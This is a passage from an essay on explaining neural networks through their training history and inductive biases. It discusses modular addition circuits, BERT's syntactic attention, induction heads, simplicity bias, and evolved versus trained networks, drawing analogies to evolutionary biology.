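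Chance determines smaller details, such as which frequency each neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 neurons with a modulus of 23. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned in a neuron comes to dominate it. Individual neurons are noisy, but their errors cancel when the network adds up their outputs, much as in a majority vote.

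*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that this competition does not always produce a winner, since a network with only one neuron can fail to settle on a single frequency. An appendix by the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol extends the result to a region of starting weights. The counterexample does not contradict the theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The result does show that the number of neurons is part of the explanation, and that training a neuron on modular addition does not guarantee that it will specialise.

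### Running the history again

Nearly all these claims about *why* rest on retraining networks under changed conditions. Varma and colleagues reduced the dataset, and Zhong and colleagues varied the attention. Wang and colleagues made a tenth of the training answers random and tried four strengths of weight decay. With no weight decay, their network memorised all the training data, including the random answers, and got no test sums right. With a little, it learned to add but also memorised the random answers. With more, it learned to add without memorising the random answers. With twice as much again, training failed.

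Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) point out that researchers can test "why" claims about networks by retraining them under changed conditions, whereas biologists can seldom rerun evolution. Breeders can select for a trait in several separate lines, and Mayr discussed such experiments, but nobody can give warblers a million years of mild winters to see whether they still migrate. If researchers have recorded a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, they can also repeat that particular run with one thing changed. This lets them test a claim about how that network came to be as it is, whereas a set of fresh runs lets them test what usually happens.

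How much such an experiment reveals depends on what the researchers measure. Test accuracy revealed ungrokking but could not have distinguished the Clock from the Pizza, because both add perfectly. Even when a change alters the outcome, the experiment may not show how. The dispute over weight decay persists, although anyone can retrain without it, because several theories predict that removing it will matter.

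Modular addition is also an unusually easy case. Researchers can list every possible input, they know the right answers, and a training run takes so little compute that they can repeat it hundreds of times. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even though a single circuit solves the task. Varma and colleagues think their theory depends on a clear gap between circuits that memorise and circuits that compute. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in efficiency and in how fast training builds them. They add that efficiency is harder to define when no circuit gets every training example right.

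The screening-off equation applies to large models because it doesn't depend on size. It guarantees that some account of a large model's outputs in terms of its weights exists, but not that anyone can find or understand it. Researchers have begun to find such accounts for arithmetic. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar wave patterns in large pretrained language models. It also lists several competing proposals for why such patterns emerge, including margin maximisation, but describes a precise theoretical explanation as an open problem.

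## The case that a network must be explained through its training

Nobody has explained a whole language model as fully as researchers have explained networks that do modular addition, and there are two reasons to doubt that they can do so from the finished weights alone. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks that analyzing a finished model often produces a plausible explanation that researchers can check only against the training history. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording think that what a trained network computes may be too complicated to state briefly, but that its architecture, objective and learning rule are easy to state.

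### The cuckoo's host and the prinia's egg

Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, uses the cuckoo to show how a true observation can support a false story. Birds eagerly feed the cuckoo chicks that hatch in their nests. They appear to be tricked into this once we consider how the cuckoo's habits evolved, but for centuries Europeans believed that the cuckoo's egg honoured the host and that the host fed the chick out of Christian hospitality.

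Saphra uses the term "interpretability creationism" for analysing a model's final state while ignoring how it developed. A researcher who finds an attention pattern that matches English grammar might wrongly assume that the model relies on it. Saphra points out that the pattern could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that was never useful.

Her second bird is the tawny-flanked prinia, an African species in which each female's eggs have their own pattern of swirls and speckles. According to *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a later essay by Saphra, European scientists took the patterns for camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a prinia tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, a parasite that lays in other birds' nests. Much of the evidence for his idea is historical. Egg patterns are more elaborate on continents where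 such parasites have a longer history, and when a host species spreads to an island without them, its eggs gradually lose their markings.

Both examples concern what a trait is for, which is an ultimate question, so we should expect history to help answer it. They are less convincing as evidence that explaining a mechanism requires history. An ornithologist could learn whether a prinia uses the markings to recognise her eggs by swapping eggs between nests and seeing which ones she throws out.

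For networks, Saphra therefore also has to argue that experiments on the finished model can mislead. Switching off a component gives the rest of the network activations unlike any it had in training, and its output may get worse for that reason alone. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she imagines a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French, and says the neuron may just interact strongly with other parts of the model. She suggests also checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly produces arise together in training.

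In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra accepts that researchers can make some claims without studying a model's training, such as which neurons in the finished model respond to which properties. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions. She proposes that researchers who analyse a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

She gives an example from her own work, in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers from many random starting points and found that the finished models fell into clusters, which handled new text differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in one cluster or another, but the models in the worse cluster might just have been moving more slowly towards the better one. Earlier checkpoints showed that some models moved to the better cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly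 attached to it. The researchers could not have settled the question from the finished models alone, because their claim was about training.

### Suppressing a grammatical structure

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tested Saphra's approach on BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Each attention module in BERT contains several heads, each with its own pattern of attention between words. Some heads specialise in one grammatical relation. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might link "nests" most strongly to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

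Earlier researchers had found such heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues later compared 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, and those with more of the structure had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. The damage from removing these heads is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that BERT needs them for grammar.

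They then followed the structure through training. For each grammatical relation, they picked the head that was best at finding the related word. They scored the structure by the percentage of words that these heads linked most strongly to the correct partner. They tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

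To date a sudden change in a score f, they looked for the training step t at which this quantity is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose the score is 10% at step 15,000, 12% at step 20,000 and 35% at step 25,000. With Δ = 5,000, the quantity at step 20,000 is 23 − 2 = 21 percentage points.

In all three of their own runs, the structure appeared abruptly, about 20,000 steps into training. The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and grammar began to improve sharply just after the structure score levelled off.

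Since one change can precede another without causing it, Chen and colleagues also intervened in training. They added a term to the loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_words is the usual loss for predicting hidden words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The results below are averages over three runs.

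| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training worsened both the loss and the grammar. Suppressing it for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Chen and colleagues think that the structure competes with another strategy, which relies more on distant context and which suppressed models began to learn at about step 6,000. Models did worst when suppression ended while they were switching to this strategy. When suppression lasted much longer, the structure never rose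 suddenly.

These results are good evidence that BERT normally acquires its grammar through this structure or something closely related to it. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary, which seems too strong, because the suppressed models still scored well above 50%. The penalty also made the models pay less attention to nearby words in general, and because grammatically linked words are often close together, that alone could have hurt their grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention may have changed some related factor, but they reply that even when they shifted the timing of the structure, the improvement in grammar still came after it.

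By comparing models with different training, Chen and colleagues explain why some acquired better grammar than others, which is an ultimate explanation. Their experiment does not show that a finished BERT uses these heads when it judges a sentence. The model could have needed them only while it was learning grammar. To find out whether it still uses them, a researcher has to test the trained weights.

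### Heads that change function during training

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve language models of 70 million to 7 billion weights, and tracked individual heads across eight checkpoints in seven of those models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. Function-vector heads carry a compact code for a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples, such as giving the opposite of each word.

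Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many strong function-vector heads had earlier scored highly as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

The models began to improve at tasks demonstrated by examples at about the time induction heads appeared. Saphra's test is whether a structure and its ability arise together, and by that test induction heads look responsible. But when Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads in finished models with more than a billion weights, sparing the strongest function-vector heads, accuracy fell little, about as much as when they disabled heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads lowered accuracy much more. Perhaps induction heads produced the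 first gains and function-vector heads took over later. If so, the timing would help explain the early checkpoints but would be poor evidence of how the finished model does these tasks.

Experiments on finished models had also led some earlier researchers to conclude wrongly that induction heads were responsible for in-context learning. This was partly because a few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, and the researchers attributed the effect of removing these heads to induction. Yin and Steinhardt corrected the mistake without the training history, by choosing more carefully which heads to disable. But the history may explain why function-vector heads in finished models tend to have unusually high induction scores, since many of them used to be induction heads.

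Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. They also consider an alternative, that the heads that seem to change actually combine induction with some other mechanism, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads out. They suggest testing the conjecture by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop. This would parallel what Chen and colleagues did to BERT. Until someone tries it, we know the order in which the heads appear but not whether the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

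Timing can also separate structures that researchers have grouped together. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks induction heads and the tendency of heads to attend to the first token of a text. In models with about a billion weights trained on one collection of text, one emerged after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) similarly tracks patterns of activation, such as one that responds to irregular plural nouns, and estimates when each becomes causally important to the model's performance.

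### What the finished weights can show

A defender of Mayr's distinction can accept all these findings and still deny that history belongs in a proximate explanation. An intervention on the final weights tests what a component does now. If the training history leads a researcher to a better hypothesis about that component, the history is evidence about the mechanism without being part of it, just as an architect's old drawings are evidence about where the pipes run.

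A good test of this reply is a component that mattered early in training and does little at the end. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found one in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. If m is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for the others, its selectivity is

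(m − r) / (m + r)

so a neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and fell over the next few.

Disabling the most selective neurons in these layers did more damage early in training than later, and in the finished network it did less damage than disabling neurons at random. Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity there. The networks ended up significantly less accurate when the penalty applied from the start, but accuracy hardly changed when it began after five passes. They conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are left over from a phase in which they were useful, though they do not know how the neurons helped.

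(In the Quanta interview, Saphra uses selective neurons as an example of a vestigial feature and says that preventing them improves performance. Earlier experiments on smaller networks had sometimes found this, but in ResNet-50 prevention from the start did harm.)

The reply works well in this case. Someone who only noticed the selective neurons might think they were essential, but disabling them in the finished network is enough to show that they aren't. Their importance during the first pass doesn't help explain how the network now classifies a photograph. It does help explain why the neurons are there, and it justifies calling them vestigial, which means that they once did more.

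Chen and colleagues raise the possibility of a harder case, in which a component loses its use but becomes so entangled with others that removing it still does damage. For example, suppose that component A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, component B subtracts 4, and the rest of the network contributes 6, for a total of 6. Removing A lowers the score to 2, so A looks important, but removing both A and B leaves it at 6. If checkpoints showed that A was once useful and that B developed later to cancel it, a researcher would know to remove the two together, which might save months of searching through pairs of components. But A and B cancel in the present weights, and an experiment on them can confirm it.

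### When a mechanism is too complicated to state

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes a difficulty that better experiments would not remove. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

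Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out a great deal that would improve a player's game. They therefore expect a network that plays Go well to be as complicated as good play. Networks that recognise everyday objects are hard to summarise for a similar reason. They have to learn many unrelated facts from their data, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and these facts have no short summary.

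They conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through their architectures, loss functions and learning rules, and they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They allow that someone may eventually find a compact description of trained networks, but say it should let an engineer write a powerful network directly, without training it. The account of modular addition comes close to this standard, but modular addition, like tic-tac-toe, is a much simpler task than Go.

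Lillicrap and Kording may well be right that no short description covers everything a large network does. But a short training recipe cannot take the place of one, because the same recipe produced the network's response to every photograph and so cannot explain why it called one a dog and another a cat. Researchers can also describe a single circuit briefly, even if the whole network has no brief description.

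Even when a training recipe is short, people may not understand what it will produce. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and gradient. The result is still hard to understand because the architecture, data and learning rule interact in complicated ways.

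In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) propose a level of explanation between the training recipe and a full list of mechanisms. They suspect that much of a network's structure forms in sudden transitions. If researchers could understand these one at a time, the sequence might serve as a description of the finished network. The proposal is based on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory in which learning can jump between regions of possible weights as it trades accuracy against complexity. The correspondence between these jumps and those in actual training runs is still a conjecture.

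Hoogland and colleagues describe several ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too rare to account for most of the structure, or too common to sort through. Each transition might involve most of the network, or understanding the resulting structures might not be enough to understand the whole network. The evidence so far is mixed. The grammatical structure in BERT appeared suddenly, but the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt tracked strengthened gradually from about step 16,000 until the end of training.

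### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues think that a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They compare it to physics and the study of finished mechanisms to biology, and they expect each field to help the other. A theory of training could explain how circuits form and establish when common assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network. Researchers who take finished networks apart supply the theorists with things to explain, such as the wave patterns in networks that do arithmetic.

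They repeat Saphra's comparison with evolution and hope that training will explain mechanisms as evolution explains organisms. But they say that a theory of training will be too low-level to settle questions about meaning by itself. It mainly describes coarse averages, so it would not identify which heads in a particular model encode a task. This division is close to the one Mayr wanted in biology.

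### A test for the need for history

Training history would be *part* of a proximate explanation only if two networks with identical weights but different histories could process the same input differently. They cannot while the weights are fixed, because a network's past affects its processing only through its weights.

Researchers could still find that they need a model's training history in practice. Suppose two teams receive the same finished model, with equal time and computing power, and one team also receives the checkpoints and training records. Both then predict what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs and with various components disabled. If the team with the records did reliably better across many models, a proximate account built without them would be missing something that matters for prediction. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yin and Steinhardt made this comparison. The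 result would have practical consequences because companies that give outsiders some access to a model's internals rarely share its intermediate checkpoints, as Saphra points out in the Quanta interview.

The team without the records could then try to confirm the other team's account on the finished weights. If it succeeded, the training history would have been a way of finding the mechanism. If two accounts implied the same result for every possible experiment on those weights and differed only about the past, they would be rival accounts of how the network came to be, not of how it works.

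## Whether the objective explains the outcome when some solutions are easier to reach

A complete training record shows how a network's weights changed, but not how much of the result is due to the training objective. People often explain a feature of a network by saying that it lowered the loss, much as biologists explain a trait by saying that natural selection favoured it. Following Stephen Jay Gould, Scholl and Pigliucci say that selection is enough of an explanation by itself only when the variation it acts on is abundant, small and undirected. Gould called such variation "isotropic".

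Suppose selection favours longer legs in a population of deer. If every generation contains many slightly different leg lengths, selection determines each step of the change, and a biologist can explain the change without describing how legs grow. But if deer could develop legs of only two lengths, selection would explain why the longer legs spread, while development would explain why they were that length.

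Variation is directed when bodies tend to change in ways that happen to help. Scholl and Pigliucci describe a goat that was born with paralysed front legs and hopped on its hind legs. Dissection after its death showed several changes that suited its body to walking on two legs. A biologist who found the same changes throughout a species might have attributed them to a long series of small, selected steps, but this goat acquired them in one lifetime.

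According to Brown, evolutionary biologists widely accept that some variants are more likely than others in the short term, but most expect the effect of these differences to disappear over evolutionary time. Researchers who study how development affects evolution disagree. They cite features that related species have kept from a common ancestor, and evidence that shared developmental mechanisms protect some of these features against mutations and environmental changes.

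### Digit loss in salamanders

Developmental bias is the tendency of development to produce some variants more readily than others. In 1985 Alberch and Gale studied it in salamanders and frogs, many species of which have lost bones from their toes. Scholl and Pigliucci report that the pattern of loss was similar within each group but differed between the two.

Alberch and Gale then treated the limb buds of the axolotl, a large salamander, with colchicine, a toxin that stops cells from dividing. The treated buds contained fewer cells, and the feet that grew from them lacked several bones. The skeleton of a treated foot was nearly identical to that of a normal foot in *Hemidactylium scutatum*, a smaller species. Selection for a smaller body could therefore have produced that foot as a side effect, even if having fewer toe bones gave no advantage.

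The experiment shows that a smaller limb bud is enough to produce this foot, but not that the species evolved this way. Fewer toe bones might also have been useful. Scholl and Pigliucci acknowledge this possibility but think that biologists who favour it now have to supply the evidence. That seems fair, since the bias explains which bones are missing and a general appeal to selection doesn't.

### From weights to functions

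In the one-weight model that had to turn 2 into 6, only a weight of 3 brought the loss to zero, so anyone who knew the objective and the example could work out the result. In a large network, an enormous number of weight settings fit the same training data, and many of them give different answers to new inputs. All of these settings lower the loss, so the objective alone can't explain why training produced one rather than another. The explanation must also include the inductive bias, the tendency of the architecture and training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others.

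A neuron with two weights shows where such a bias can come from. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Both weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The only training example is A, with target output 1.

| Answers to A, B and C | All random weights | Random weights that fit the example | Weights after training |
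|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a function, meaning a complete list of answers. The weights are equally likely to point in any direction, but some functions are much more likely than others, and two are impossible. Brown makes the same point about organisms, whose mutations can be isotropic even when the resulting traits are not.

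Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that assigns a function f to each setting of the weights θ. The probability P(f) is the chance that random weights express f. If S is the training data, the chance of f among random weights that fit S is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for a function that fits S, and zero for any other. P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit, which is 1/2 in the example. The data rule functions out, but the relative chances of the remaining functions are the same as they were before training.

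The table's last column is for a neuron that starts with random weights and trains in tiny steps until it gets A right. It differs from the previous column because training on A changes only w₁. A neuron that starts with a negative w₁ stops with w₁ barely above zero, and if w₂ is negative, its answer to C is then almost always 0. This makes the answers 1, 0, 0 more common than they are among random weights that fit. The optimizer therefore adds its own bias to the map's, and we need evidence from real networks to tell which matters more.

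### Why simple functions are more probable

The two most probable functions in the table, all 1s and all 0s, are also the simplest to describe. For larger networks, researchers measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's answers. A short program can print "01" sixty-four times, but for a typical random string of 128 digits no program is much shorter than the string itself. No general method can calculate K exactly, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, estimate it with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which uses an idea similar to file compression and counts the new patterns found while scanning the string.

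The probability of a function then has an approximate upper limit:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. The formula only rules out high probabilities for complex functions, so a simple function may still be rare.

Even if a network is much more likely to express any given simple function than any given complex one, it could still usually express a complex one, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K). About 1,000 functions have a complexity of 10 and about a million have a complexity of 20, but each of the million is about a thousandth as likely, so the two groups are equally probable. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), the more complex group would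 be 32 times as probable as the simpler one.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived this limit in 2018 for a much wider range of maps from inputs to outputs, including maps from genotype to phenotype. In RNA, the sequence of letters is the genotype and the folded shape is a phenotype, and some shapes result from far more sequences than others. Mingard and colleagues describe work by Schaper and Louis on the "arrival of the frequent", which predicts that evolution reaches a shape with a probability roughly proportional to its share of random sequences. A later study found this pattern in natural RNA. A rare shape might function better, but selection can't favour it until it appears, just as training could hardly reward the bare lists that the news summariser almost never wrote.

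### Separating the map from the optimizer

In their 2020 paper, Mingard and colleagues tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) mostly follows the bias of the map. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers to 100 new images, counted each distinct list of 100 answers as a different function, and repeated the run a million times from new random weights.

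About 10^30 such lists are possible, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 of the new images wrong. If training had chosen among the lists at random, the network would have done no better than chance.

For comparison, Mingard and colleagues needed networks with random weights that happened to fit all 10,000 training images. Drawing weights until a network fit would have taken far too long, so they instead drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

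The two methods had 913 functions in common. These made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The average error was 1.88% after training and 1.61% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures and optimizers, and for film reviews and photographs of clothing. The map therefore explains most of why training on these tasks reached a function that handles new inputs well.

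The optimizer still made some difference. With a different optimizer and loss, increasing the batch size from 32 images to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That is reasonable when a random choice would give an error of 50%, but an engineer might care a great deal about doubling the error.

When Mingard and colleagues gave random labels to a fifth of the training images, random draws and training runs agreed much less. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Random draws also did better on new images, with an average error of 5.8% against 13.4%. The researchers suggest that training follows the map's bias only when that bias is strong enough to outweigh everything else that affects an optimizer.

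In a 2023 paper, Chiang and colleagues also sampled weights at random and concluded that the bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain why networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues count this paper among several studies that argue for a bias towards simplicity but could not vary that bias by much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their success. Alberch and Gale had avoided this problem by changing the size of the limb bud, and Mingard and colleagues looked for something similar to change in a network.

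They varied the spread of the starting weights because, in networks whose neurons apply the function tanh, a wider spread weakens the preference for simple functions. Each network had ten layers of 40 neurons and answered yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. They trained it on 64 of the strings until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starts, with a spread of either 1 or 8.

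When the correct function was simple, the networks with the wider spread made many more errors. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among the roughly 2 × 10^19 functions that fitted the training strings did no better than chance.

Networks with the wider spread were still biased toward simple functions. The simplest were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex ones. With a spread of 1, every level of complexity was about equally probable. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this study, says that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. "Exactly" seems too strong, because in the 2023 version the curve is only nearly flat and depends on an estimate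 of K.

Starting with a wider spread of weights may also change the course of training. To check for this, Mingard and colleagues used only random weights and the training data to predict how complex the learned functions should be. The prediction fitted both kinds of network well. They also found that a wider spread led to worse results on handwritten digits and small photographs, but this evidence is weaker because those networks were too large for the same calculation.

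Neither study approaches the scale of a language model. In the 2020 experiments, doubling the number of test images would have required roughly squaring the number of samples. Both studies also consider networks that get every training example right, which a language model can't do because the same words can have several continuations.

Even a small network can fit its training data perfectly before it generalises. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped training their addition networks at the first perfect training score, they would have seen almost no generalisation and missed most of the training that built the final circuit.

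Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than the one toward simplicity. One example is the preference for wide margins, which helped explain why neurons in the addition networks specialise.

### One image from two networks

These experiments treat two networks as the same if they give the same answers, so a bias towards certain functions does not explain how a network computes the function it has learned. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that compute the same function in different ways.

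Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. The software then made altered copies of the parents' networks, changing their weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Users chose whatever looked interesting, and eventually this produced a network that draws a skull.

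Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks' images looked identical.

Because the only input is a position, each neuron's activation can also be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained through the later ones, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network contained a patchwork of unrelated patterns that became symmetrical only in the final image. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights, which could widen the mouth or close one eye in the evolved network but distorted the skull in the trained one.

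They describe the trained network as fractured, because it represents the two halves of the skull separately when one representation would do for both, and as entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They trace the difference to the order of events. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, between steps 20 and 36, and later images inherited it, whereas gradient descent went from random weights straight towards the finished skull.

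If f is the function and m the mechanism that computes it, the chance of getting both is

P(f, m) = P(f) × P(m | f)

The simplicity experiments concern the first factor. The skull shows that the second can matter too, because the two networks that draw it have the same f but different m. Someone who knew only the target image and the architecture couldn't have predicted whether the network would use the same computation for both halves of the face. The Clock and the Pizza also showed that one task can lead to two mechanisms, but its networks had different kinds of attention. The skull networks have the same architecture, and their mechanisms differ because of how the search went.

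One objection to the comparison is that the trained network might be well organised, but with each feature spread over many neurons, so that single neurons don't reveal it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by recombining the activations along their main directions of variation, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

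It is harder to know how typical the evolved networks are. Kumar and colleagues analyse the skull and two other images out of thousands. People, who tend to like symmetry, chose every ancestor of these images. Gradient descent may also not be the cause of the disorder. When earlier researchers ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with one of its images as a fixed target, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that searching for a single fixed goal leads to disorder whatever the algorithm.

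Another possibility is that nearly all weight settings that draw this skull are disorganised. Gradient descent would then have reached the most common kind of mechanism, and the human breeders would have found a rare exception. Kumar and colleagues don't compare their networks with random weights that happen to draw a skull, and finding such weights would probably be impossible in practice.

A network trained on one image also doesn't show what a large model does, because a network that draws a single skull would gain little from a general representation of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues propose training networks on two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually far more, to see whether a shared representation emerges. Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed in all three with the same numbers of chickens,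 ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it had separate ways of adding. But a single mechanism for addition would fail in the same way if it received worse input in the second case. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that doesn't show whether its mechanisms had merged.

### What the ultimate explanation has to include

These results add to the ultimate explanation of a network but leave the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes intact. How the network draws a skull is still a different question from why its weights came to draw it that way, and the lean version never required selection or an objective to be the whole answer to the second. The objective alone can explain why a network fits its data at all, but not why it fits them with one function or mechanism rather than another.

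The enlarged explanation includes facts that sound proximate, since the parameter-function map describes how weights turn inputs into answers. But the map covers every network with a given architecture, including those that training never produced, while a proximate explanation needs only the weights of the network being explained. Similarly, the way limb buds grow is part of how a salamander gets its toes, and also helps explain which feet evolution was likely to produce.

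In the formula for P(f | S), the data determine which functions remain, and the map determines how probable each of them is. The result depends on both, as the area of a rectangle depends on both its sides, so it would be a mistake to attribute one percentage of the outcome to the objective and the rest to the bias. Researchers can still measure what happens when they change one and keep the other fixed.

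Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large language models may develop separate arithmetic for calculus problems, because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, before their arithmetic is good enough for calculus to build on. Researchers could test this by training several copies of a model on the same text in two orders, one with arithmetic first and one with everything mixed, and comparing them at the same loss. They would then find the components that add numbers in plain sums, disable them, and check whether the model can still add in the middle of a calculus problem.

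If the models trained on arithmetic first used the same components in both settings and those trained on the mixed text did not, the order of the data would be part of the explanation, because both groups had the same objective and text. If the result varied as much between random starts as between orders, chance would explain more than order. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a different architecture. If every model ended up with the same mechanism, they could explain it by the objective and the text and leave out the bias, as a biologist can leave out development when variation is equally likely in every direction.

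## Training on data the network helped to produce

In the experiments on inductive bias, researchers fixed the training data before training began. Many networks instead train on data that they or earlier networks produced or influenced. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it trains on. Developers who collect text from the web also collect text that earlier models wrote, and some deliberately train new models on such text. When people act on a model's predictions, they change the records its developers will use to train the next version.

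To explain why such a network has its weights, we must therefore mention what a network did, just as we must mention which mates peahens chose to explain the peacock's tail. It is less clear whether this merges the proximate and ultimate questions about a network or only makes the ultimate question harder to answer separately.

### Reinforcement learning

Suppose a policy has two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5. If π is the probability of the better response, the average reward is J = π + 0.5(1 − π). With one adjustable number for each response, as for the news summariser, the slope for the better response is

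π(1 − J)

At π = 0.5, the average reward is 0.75 and the slope is 0.125. At π = 0.01, the average reward is 0.505 and the slope is about 0.005. In this second case the better response, like the summariser's bare lists, is too rare for training to strengthen it much.

The difference grows over a training run. If training follows these slopes exactly, with a learning rate of 0.1, after 500 steps the policy that began at 50% gives the better response about 98% of the time, while the policy that began at 1% gives it about 2% of the time. In practice, training estimates the slopes from samples, which can make matters worse. A batch of 100 responses from the second policy has a 37% chance of not including the better one. In such a batch, every response earns 0.5, so the data contain no evidence that a higher reward is possible.

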